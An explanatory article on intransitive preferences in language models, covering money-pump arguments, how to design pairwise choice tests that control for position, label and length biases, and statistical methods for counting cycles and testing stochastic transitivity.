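# Intransitive preferences in language models and whether repeated deliberation settles them

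## What an intransitive preference is

Preferences are intransitive when someone prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, but does not prefer the first to the third. For example, a person might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, but water to tea, so that the three preferences form a circle. Economists and psychologists have studied such circles in people since at least the 1950s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce them when researchers ask them to choose between two options at a time.

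Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give an example in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models whom to sacrifice in every possible pair of characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The model gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

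None of these answers is strange by itself, but together they don't give a consistent order in which the model would sacrifice the three people. The first two answers put the athlete first and the old woman last, while the third puts the old woman ahead of the athlete. If the car had to hit one of the three, the answers wouldn't determine which, because for each person there is another whom the model would sooner sacrifice.

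### Preference relations and utility numbers

A preference relation specifies which options in a set the chooser considers at least as good as which others. "A is at least as good as B" is usually written A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. The chooser strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

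A relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. People's preferences are often incomplete. For example, a person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, yet not consider the two equally bad. A relation is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together always imply A ≽ C. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that leads back to its start, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

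Transitivity can fail without a cycle of this kind. The encyclopedia's example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before it. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference is not transitive here, even though the strict preferences form no cycle.

A test that makes the model name one of two options makes its preferences complete. If the test also leaves no ties, a model that picks A over B and B over C, but not A over C, must have picked C over A. Longer cycles then add nothing new, because each one contains a cycle of three. In the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, for example, if C is picked over A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A is picked over C, then A, C and D do.

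Much of the interest in transitivity comes from its role in representing preferences as numbers. A utility representation assigns a number u(A) to each option A so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive.

Numbers can represent a preference relation only if it is complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. A cycle would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself.

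Conversely, we can build numerical scores from preferences that are complete and transitive. Each option's score is the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≽ A by completeness, so B's score counts every option that A's score counts. It also counts B itself, which A's score does not, so B's score is strictly higher. For the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so 100, 7 and 0 would represent the same preferences.

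Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, apply this to moral judgement. In their example, a model must choose among three military targets of equal value to the operation. Striking the first makes civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second damages an ally's tanks, and striking the third destroys a religious site. If the model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third and the third worse than the first, its answers cannot come from a single scale of wrongness, however sensible its justification for each. Answers that do fit a single scale, however, don't establish that the model weighed anything moral.

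### Reading preferences from a model's answers

Here, a "preference" is a pattern in choices. The word does not imply that a model wants anything or has experiences. Economics has a precedent for this usage. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, without any reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists still treat a preference as something in the mind. For language models, the choice-based definition is safer because it assumes less. Chawla and colleagues adopt a version of it when they write that a model behaves as if preference orderings generated its answers, and they say they are not explaining the mechanism.

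The philosopher Donald Davidson held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefer", much as it is part of the meaning of "longer than". Someone who agrees with him might say that a model with cyclic choices has no preferences among those options. The choices would still be cyclic, but the finding would need a different name.

A second complication, which the textbook definitions don't closely match, is that a language model can answer the same question with A on one occasion and B on the next. This is because it normally produces its answer by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from a probability distribution. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of a preference, so testers work with choice probabilities instead. Chawla and colleagues estimated these by putting each pair to the model in four wordings and in both orders, sampling every version several times, and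 counting the answers. Wasson and colleagues took them directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of each possible answer. With either method, "the model prefers A to B" means that it picks A more than half the time.

A model can give cyclic answers even when its choice probabilities rank the options consistently. Suppose it picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 0.7, and its answers are independent. A tester who asks each question once will see A beat B, B beat C and C beat A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. About one in five such tests will therefore produce a cycle. Transitivity also has to be redefined for probabilities, and there are weaker and stronger definitions.

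### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s.

Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap to an option it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C, which the agent prefers to A, so it pays and takes C. The trader then offers B, which the agent prefers to C, and the agent pays again. Finally, the trader offers A, which the agent prefers to B, and it pays a third time. The agent now holds A again but is 3 units poorer, and its preferences allow the same three trades to be repeated.

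The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a case in which intransitive preferences look almost reasonable. An academic in 1955 can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The academic thinks a step up in rank is worth $500 of salary, but prefers the lowest rank to the highest because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract can collect $60 over three changes and leave the academic with the original offer.

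The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assumptions behind the argument. First, the options can be combined with money or another good the agent cares about. Second, each preferred swap is worth some non-zero payment to the agent, however much it has already paid. Stamps and contracts easily meet these conditions. It is less clear what the conditions would mean for a model that has only compared jokes, or victims of a runaway car. Experiments can test whether models pay when a tester offers them such trades.

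The main reply is that the agent can plan ahead. If it knows in advance that exactly three offers are coming, it can reason from the last offer back to the first, a method known as backward induction. At the third offer it would hold B, having spent 2 units, and would pay a third unit for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A at a total cost of 3 units, while refusing means keeping C at a cost of 1. The agent prefers C to A, so it will refuse the second offer. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between keeping A for nothing and getting C for 1 unit, and it accepts. It ends with something it prefers to what it had, at a price it was willing to pay, and the money pump takes only 1 unit from it.

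Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepted this reply but constructed a pump that foresight does not stop, in which the trader keeps making offers. Critics could still object that the reasoning has the agent continue to trust its own rationality at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) addressed this objection in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

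The Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the problem. The agent holds A and knows that it will get up to three offers, of which it can accept only one. The first is to keep A and pay 1 unit, the second is to swap A for B at no charge, and the third is to swap A for C at no charge. The agent would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. It would accept the second because it prefers B to C and knows that refusing B would lead it to take C. At the first offer, its choice is therefore between B and A minus 1 unit, so it pays if it prefers A to B by more than 1 unit. This foresight leads it to pay for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

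Another reply is that, in the three-trade version, an agent that remembers having given up A can decline to buy it back. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to the formal argument, though its author does not conclude that cyclic preferences are acceptable. Gustafsson's answer depends on why the agent declines. If it refuses a trade that it prefers, all things considered, it acts against its own preferences. If it has changed its preferences to escape the pump, it seems to concede that the old ones were at fault. And if it now dislikes buying A back because it once had A for free, it is letting a sunk cost decide a present choice.

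The last of these answers seems the most open to dispute. An agent may care about the course of events as well as about what it ends up holding. *A confusion about preference orderings*, another LessWrong discussion, describes an agent that is content to cycle through A, B and C forever, and even to pay for it, because it likes that history of the world. Its preferences among whole histories could be acyclic. But without some limit on how finely the options may be described, this defence makes any sequence of choices consistent.

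Whether the appeal to memory works for a language model also depends on the set-up. A model that receives each question in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier answers unless the tester supplies one. If it has that record, the model may refuse a trade or revise a choice. Gustafsson's point about the original preferences still holds if the model revises its choice, but the revision may be what someone who needs a usable answer wants.

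Even if these replies are right and the agent never loses money, it still has no best option among A, B and C. If it chooses by elimination, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. Starting with A against B leads it to choose C, because A beats B and then loses to C. Starting with B against C leads it to choose A, and starting with C against A leads it to choose B.

### Condorcet winners and top cycles

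In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in pairwise choice. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed how majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter ranks the options consistently. The top cycle is the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. The examples below assume no ties.

| Options | Pairwise results | Condorcet winner | Top cycle |
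|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A beats B and C; B beats C | A | A alone |
| Three | A beats B; B beats C; C beats A | None | A, B, C |
| Four | A beats B; B beats C; C beats A; all three beat D | None | A, B, C |
| Four | A beats B, C and D; B beats C; C beats D; D beats B | A | A alone |
| Four | A beats B; B beats C; C beats A; A and B beat D; D beats C | None | A, B, C, D |

In the fourth row, the choices contain a cycle, so no utility numbers can represent them. But the cycle includes only options other than A, which is still the clear first choice. A model whose choices contain many cycles may therefore still be able to pick a best option.

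The last row differs from the third only in that D beats C, which is enough to put D in the top cycle. D loses to both A and B, but it beats C, which beats A, which beats B. Membership in the top cycle is thus a generous standard. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a narrower one, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option if some rival beats both that option and everything that option beats. The rule excludes D here because B beats both D and C, the only option that D beats. A, B and C remain, and neither standard separates them.

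This raises two questions for anyone who relies on a model's choices. How often do the model's preferences contain cycles, especially among its most preferred options? And does deliberation, in a single pass or over many rounds, move the model out of a cycle to an option it would also have reached from a different starting point?

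## Asking a model for pairwise choices

A pairwise test takes a list of options and estimates a choice probability for each pair. The tester then looks for cycles in those probabilities. A badly designed question can produce a cycle even when the model has no preference.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses the options, which should be comparable under a single question and similar in length and style. Chawla and colleagues used four sets of 50 items. Two were jokes and Moral Machine characters, which people rank differently. The other two were cities, compared by population, and isotopes, compared by half-life. Sets like these are a useful check because their correct order is known, so any cycle must include a mistake.

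A pairwise question names two options and asks the model to choose one. In the template from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the model reads two descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and must answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Asking for a ranking of the whole list would take fewer queries, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The model's preference between two options may also depend on what else is on the list. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models compare three responses, then replaced one of them. The preference between the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.

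Next, the tester gives the model every pair in both orders, with several wordings and varied labels. Chawla and colleagues, for example, used four wordings to ask the model which joke was funnier. Two gave the model the role of a comedian and two did not, and the two in each group phrased the instruction differently. The tester runs each version M times, each in a new conversation.

The number of calls grows quickly because a list of n options has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 options. With four wordings, two orders and M samples of each combination, each pair needs 8M calls. If M is 10, the full test needs 98,000 calls for each model. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which would make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to select the most informative pairs to ask about. This saves money, but a tester can check three options directly for a cycle only if the model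 has compared all three pairs.

Finally, the tester counts the answers. If the model picked A 50 times and B 30 times, its choice probability for A is 50/80, or 0.625. Refusals and ties complicate the count. Chawla and colleagues discard any answer that does not name one of the two labels, so some pairs end up with fewer answers than others. If a model refuses 60 of 80 times, then picks A 14 times and B 6 times in the rest, its choice probability for A is 0.7. But that figure comes from only 20 answers, and the refusals may be the more important finding.

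If the question allows ties, the tester has to decide how to count them. With 20 answers for A, 10 for B and 50 ties, leaving out the ties gives A a probability of 0.67, while counting each tie as half a win for each option gives 0.56. A is ahead either way, but only the second figure shows how close the pair is.

### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

Of the two ways to get a choice probability, repeated sampling works with any model, including one that reasons before it answers. However, it requires many calls, and the estimate still has some random error.

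The result also depends on the sampling settings, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Top-p and top-k truncation remove unlikely tokens, so a tester who wants the full distribution has to turn both off.

For a one-token answer, we can calculate what temperature does. The model gives every token a score called a logit. If u(A) and u(B) are the logits of the two labels and τ is the temperature, then, ignoring all other tokens, the model picks A with probability

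P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ)).

If A's logit is 0.4 higher than B's, the probability of choosing A is 0.60 at a temperature of 1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 1 at zero. For a given wording and order, temperature therefore doesn't change which answer is more likely, but it does change how much more likely it is, which matters for any test of transitivity that uses the size of the probabilities. When the model reasons first, temperature also affects every token of the reasoning, and the formula no longer describes the final choice.

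The other method, reading first-token probabilities, needs one call per version of the question and has no sampling error. Wasson and colleagues needed 252 readings per model to cover 126 pairs of moral violations in both orders. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. They also switched reasoning off, because the method reads the answer before any reasoning. The method therefore cannot show what a model would choose after deliberating.

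The first token a model generates may also not be its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. A model may begin with "I believe the answer is A", so that the first token is not a label. Or it may begin with "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is an article but can be mistaken for a choice of option A.

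A tester can detect the first problem by adding up the probabilities of the two labels. In the tests of Wasson and colleagues, the total averaged at least 98% for every model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found only 76% for Llama 3.1 70B. The second problem is harder to detect because the label still has a high probability, but for the wrong reason.

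Studies disagree on how much the choice of method matters. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first-token reading and the written answer disagreed on more than 60% of subjective questions. By contrast, *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, found no significant difference in accuracy between sampled answers and label probabilities for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o.

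These results don't conflict, because *MORABLES* compared two readings of the same first token and didn't test longer written answers. It also used only 100 questions and measured overall accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. A test for cycles depends on those individual answers, so it seems safer to sample written answers and use first-token probabilities as a check.

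### How position bias creates a cycle

A model that always picks the option named first can appear to have cyclic preferences when it has none. Asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

If the third question is "A or C?" instead, the same model picks A, and its answers form the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C. Position bias can therefore hide a lack of preferences as well as create a cycle. A tester who chooses each order at random and asks each pair once will find a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Asking every pair in both orders solves the problem here, because each option then wins half the time, which correctly shows no preference.

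Real models are less extreme, but the bias can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 recorded runs in which a model chose between two texts. The share of choices for the first text ranged from 11%, for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries, to 92%, for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items. The bias also varied within one model, as two runs of the same GPT-3.5 test on the same day gave 11% and 49%. These are old models, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

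In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster measured the bias more directly in twelve models by offering each a choice between two identical investment portfolios, so that only position and label could affect the choice. Their index is 1 if the two labels get equal probability and 0 if one label gets all of it. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. Yet when one portfolio had higher return and lower risk, all twelve models favoured it after correction for position. Position seems to matter most when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a cycle is easiest to create.

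An experimenter can combine the answers from both orders by averaging either the probabilities or the logit gaps. Suppose X's logit is 5 higher than Y's when X comes first, but 3 lower when X comes second. At a temperature of 1, the model picks X with probability 0.99 in the first order and 0.05 in the second, for an average of 0.52. Buchanan and Foster average the logit gaps, which gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1, or a probability of 0.73.

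The plain average and the average of the gaps always agree on which option is ahead, but the plain average moves towards one half when position bias is strong, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also notes. The plain average describes what a user would get if the order were random, while the average of the gaps better estimates how much the content matters.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest instead that a model shows position bias, always picking A or always picking B, when it is indifferent but has to choose. Their evidence is that scores fitted to the average of both orders predict the model's other choices better. However, averaging would also help if the bias were an error added to a real preference. The tester should therefore average in either case, but the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

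The results for each order are also worth publishing separately. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the ranking or the violations of transitivity changed in 26 of the 30 sets they tested, and an average alone would have hidden this. Position doesn't explain every cycle, though, since Chawla and colleagues still found intransitive choices when they held both order and wording fixed.

### Labels, wording and answer format

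A model may also favour a particular label. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, the models chose some option letters more often than others, and most of the imbalance came from Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster swapped the labels together with the positions, so that a preference for either cancels out. They also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

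Chawla and colleagues label the options with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the letters only once for each pair. If the model prefers one of the two letters, the option with that letter could have an advantage in every wording and order of that pair. Drawing new letters for each call would avoid this.

Mazeika and colleagues changed the labels, the phrasing of the question, the punctuation and the language, and the scores derived from GPT-4o's choices remained highly correlated. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about cycles, because two sets of scores can correlate highly while many close pairs change places. Each set of scores also reduces the choices to a single ranking, which removes any cycles before the comparison.

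The answer format can have a larger effect. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free-form answers with multiple choice on questions about undetermined preferences. The difference was significant in 10 of 20 comparisons for GPT-5.2, 11 of 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 of 19 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The difference depended strongly on the task, so a tester can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

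An experiment from March 2026 tested how format affects the choices of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models chose which of two tasks to do, from a list of twelve. Ten tasks came from Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4, five that it had most preferred and five that it had least preferred. They ranged from designing a whimsical sea creature to creating a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Twelve tasks make 66 pairs, and the experimenter used five wordings.

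In the free-form version, the model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, identified which task the first model had chosen. In the structured version, the model had to return one of the two options. The experimenter then scored the tasks with a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts every choice from one score per option, and set the score for "Do nothing" to zero.

Each task's score had the same sign in both formats and for both models, so the format did not change which tasks ranked above doing nothing. But the size of the scores often differed substantially between formats, and for some tasks the confidence intervals did not overlap. When they could answer freely, both models also often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. The structured format did not allow refusals, so it produced more data on the disliked tasks, possibly by forcing choices the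 models would not otherwise have made. The free-form format also let the models reason, which may explain part of the difference.

The experimenter also offered sequences of two tasks, using only the structured format. A sequence's score correlated imperfectly with the sum of its two tasks' scores. Haiku 4.5 rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. These ratings are consistent, because doing two tasks is a different option from doing one, but offering options of different sizes can change what the model is comparing. We can't tell from these scores whether the choices contained cycles, because Bradley–Terry scores always form a ranking.

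### Forced choices between near-equal options

A question that allows only A or B makes a model choose even when it is indifferent. If it is indifferent among three options and effectively flips a coin for each pair, a single round of questions gives a cycle a quarter of the time. With repeated asking, each option in a pair is chosen close to half the time, but rarely exactly half. A cycle may therefore still appear if the tester counts anything above one half as a preference.

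Models may not declare a tie even when they are allowed to. Tripathi and colleagues had four models compare responses that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The models declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, they gave equal scores in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases. Some of this gap comes from the seven-point scale, which makes equal scores easy. But the pairwise question still led the models to choose on grounds they had been told not to consider.

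Other experiments found that models often choose a neutral answer when they are offered one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked for their stated preferences, the models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of cases. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how a neutral option affects a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. A hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but the scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

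By contrast, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a "Skip" option to tests of social bias rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points. When the models chose an answer, their choices looked much like the ones they made when forced to choose. Both findings can be true, since a model may often decline to choose but still favor the same answers when it does choose. The effect probably depends on the subject and on how the question presents the neutral option.

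A model that never picks the neutral answer may still have no preference. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" in 61% of the selection problems where it was the correct answer, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in only 3%. A tester could run the test with and without a neutral option and check whether the cycles involve pairs for which the model picks the neutral option when it is offered.

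### The length and style of the options

Tripathi and colleagues also measured how easily style changes a choice. They recorded which of two responses a model preferred, rewrote the losing response in longer and more complex language without changing its facts, and asked again. The preference flipped in 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% when the model scored each response separately. Making the losing response more assertive had almost the same effect. The rewriting instructions also asked for an expert tone and advanced vocabulary, so length alone may not explain the 35%.

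A model that chose by length alone would rank the options from longest to shortest, with no cycle. A cycle can appear when length decides close pairs and quality decides the others. Suppose C is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than A, but A is the longest and C the shortest. The model picks A over B and B over C because they are longer. It picks C over A because the difference in quality is large enough to detect.

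Asking in both orders doesn't remove this cycle, because an option has the same length wherever it appears in the question. The tester has to write options of similar length and style, or reword them and check whether the same cycle appears again.

### Checking a published cycle rate

Many published cycle rates leave out some of the information needed to judge them. These are the main things to look for:

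- **Pairs:** whether the testers asked every pair or only a selection, and how many valid answers they had for each.
- **Order:** whether every pair appeared in both orders, and whether cycles also occur within each order.
- **Position bias:** how often the model picked the first option, or what it did when both options were identical.
- **Labels and wording:** whether each option had each label equally often, and whether the same cycles appear in different wordings.
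- **Source of the probabilities:** for sampled answers, the temperature, any truncation and whether reasoning was on. For first-token readings, how much probability the labels had.
- **Refusals and ties:** how many there were for each pair, how the testers counted them, and whether a neutral answer was available.
- **Closeness:** how far the probabilities in each cycle are from one half.
- **Options:** whether they differ in length, style or the amount of work they describe.
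- **Raw choices:** whether the testers counted cycles in the choices themselves, before fitting any scores to them.

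## Counting cycles and telling them from random variation

Once a model has chosen between every pair of options, we can count the cycles from the number of pairs each option won. Interpreting the count is harder, because a model that follows a single ranking imperfectly also produces cycles.

### The number of cyclic triples

In any three options (a triple), either each option wins once and they form a cycle, or one option beats the other two. An option with s wins beats both members of s(s−1)/2 pairs, so it comes top in that many triples. Adding these numbers up over all the options gives the triples that are not cycles. The number of cyclic triples is therefore

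C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2),

where n is the number of options, sᵢ is the number of wins of option i, and C(m,k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m.

Suppose there are five options and A beats all the others. B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. A then has 4 wins, B and C have 2 each, and D and E have 1 each. A beats both other options in six triples, and B and C each do so in one, so 8 of the 10 triples are transitive. The other two, BCE and BDE, are cycles. Neither contains A, the Condorcet winner.

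The coefficient of consistence puts this count on a scale from 0 to 1. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, credit it to Kendall and Smith, who introduced it in 1940. It is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible, which for n options is (n³−n)/24 if n is odd and (n³−4n)/24 if n is even. With five options, the largest number is 5, which happens when every option wins twice, so two cyclic triples give a coefficient of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

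A coefficient of 0.6 is weak evidence of consistency, because a model that flipped a coin for every pair would score at least that high in 47% of tests. Coin flips make 25% of triples cyclic on average, or 2.5 of the 10 here. A score of 0.6 corresponds to two cycles, and 480 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers for five options contain two or fewer.

Every reported cycle rate should be compared with this 25%, since even a rate of 20% is close to what a model with no preferences would produce. The baseline for the coefficient depends on the number of options. Coin flips give an average of 0.5 for five options but only 0.06 for 50, because at most 5,200 of the 19,600 triples among 50 options can be cyclic, and coin flips produce 4,900 cyclic triples on average.

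Some studies instead report how many lists contain at least one cycle, which depends even more on the number of options. Wasson and colleagues point out that seven options allow 2,097,152 sets of pairwise choices, of which only 5,040, or 0.24%, are transitive. A model that chose by coin flip would therefore almost always produce a cycle. With five options, 12% of the sets are transitive.

The count is also a poor measure of how far the choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate this with the numbers 0 to 101, ranked from largest to smallest. Reversing the choice between 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing the choice between 0 and 101 creates 100, although each reversal changes only one answer. A tester who finds many cycles should therefore check whether they all contain the same pair, because one mislabelled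 answer may explain them all.

### Cycles from noise alone

Suppose a model's true ranking is A, B, C. It picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.7, close to the 0.69 that a Bradley–Terry model would give. If the tester asks about each pair once, the probability that the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108. The probability of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112. The total probability of a cycle is 22%, almost as high as the 25% for coin flips.

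More samples help if the tester takes the majority answer for each pair. The table shows how often the three majorities form a cycle, assuming all answers are independent.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | 1 sample per pair | 11 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 22% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
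| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 28% | 44% | 94% |

In the first row, the cycles disappear as the number of samples per pair increases. In the last row, the choice probabilities themselves form a cycle, so more samples make it easier to see. With one sample per pair, the two models are hard to tell apart, since one produces a cycle 22% of the time and the other 28%.

The middle rows show why it matters how close the probabilities are to one half. The model in the second row has a ranking, but 101 samples per pair barely reduce its cycles. For a model with no preference at all, the cycle rate stays at 25% for any odd number of samples. Collecting a little more data won't solve this, so a tester may do better to treat such pairs as ties.

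Extra samples remove only the variation between answers to the same question. If position or wording biases a comparison toward the wrong option, repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the biased probability. First-token probabilities have the same problem.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

To define transitivity for choice probabilities, write P(A over B) for the probability that the model picks A from the pair A and B.

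Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is also at least 1/2. If this holds for all triples, the majority choices fit a ranking, possibly with ties.

Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). If the model picks A over B with probability 0.8 and B over C with probability 0.7, it must pick A over C with probability at least 0.8. A probability of 0.75 would satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one.

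Any single-ranking model with the same independent noise on each score satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. In such a model, the probability of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their scores. A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either. A test that rejects strong stochastic transitivity therefore rejects all such models, including Bradley–Terry.

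Choices can violate the strong condition without containing a cycle. Singh and Davidov separate preferences into a part that comes from scores and a part that runs in a circle. Suppose the scores put A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and therefore A ahead of C by 2. A circular part of size 1 adds 1 to each of the first two leads and subtracts 1 from the third, making them 2, 2 and 1. The ranking is still A, B, C, but A's lead over C is now the smallest instead of the largest. With a circular part of size 3, the first two leads become 4 and C beats A by 1, so a count of cycles would detect this case but not the first.

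### Evidence for transitivity

Many tests assume that weak stochastic transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. Finding none may only mean that the tester collected too few answers. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore starts from the opposite assumption, that weak stochastic transitivity fails.

For each triple, his test compares the likelihood of the answers under the best-fitting probabilities overall with their likelihood under the best-fitting probabilities that violate weak stochastic transitivity. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second, and the result depends on the smallest value across the triples. If that value is above about 4.23, the tester can conclude at the 5% level that the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

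His formula gives the number of answers this takes. Suppose the model picks the higher-ranked option equally often in every pair. With 80 answers per pair, as in the earlier example of a test design, it must pick that option at least 50 times. If it picks that option 60% of the time, the tester needs about 105 answers per pair, and at 55% about 420. The pair A and C matters most in each triple, because reversing only that pair creates a cycle, whereas reversing only A and B swaps two neighbours in the ranking.

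Toyoda also simulated tests with 3, 10 and 15 options and between 100 and 900 answers per pair. The test succeeded more often with more answers and with probabilities further from one half. When two pairs were exact ties, its false-positive rate stayed near 5%, while the rate for an earlier method, which assumes that no pair is tied, was well above 5%. The new test assumes independent answers and the same number for every pair, so it would need to be extended for a model that refuses some questions more than others.

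Another approach is to calculate a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two models predict the data. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) compares weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allows any choice probabilities. It treats a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive. A Bayes factor can thus distinguish data that support transitivity from data that are too weak to decide, whereas a test that fails to reject transitivity cannot.

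The number of options limits how strong such evidence can be. If the unconstrained model treats all choice probabilities as equally likely beforehand, weak stochastic transitivity covers three quarters of the possibilities for three options, so even perfectly transitive data can raise the ratio only to 4/3. For five options, it covers 12% of the possibilities, and the ratio can reach 8.5. A tester who wants evidence for transitivity as well as against it therefore needs more than three options.

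### Mixtures of rankings

A violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that any single choice came from cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of Jim, a student who offers his adviser two of three places each time they meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 of the 30 times he offers that pair, so her majority choices form a cycle.

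This happens because she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and picks the nearest place. If the places are A, B and C, her ranking is A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. Two of these rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with three days in place of three voters.

To test whether some mixture of rankings could have produced the choices, we can add up the probabilities around the cycle:

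P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A ranking can satisfy at most two of these three preferences, because all three would form a cycle. The average number satisfied across rankings therefore can't exceed two. This condition must hold for every triple of options and in both directions around it, so five options, which form ten triples, give 20 conditions.

The adviser's choices have probability 2/3 on each link, so the probabilities sum to exactly 2, and a mixture of three equally weighted rankings can produce them. If every link had probability 0.9, the sum would be 2.7, and no mixture of rankings could produce those probabilities. When all the links have the same probability, the highest value a mixture allows is 2/3.

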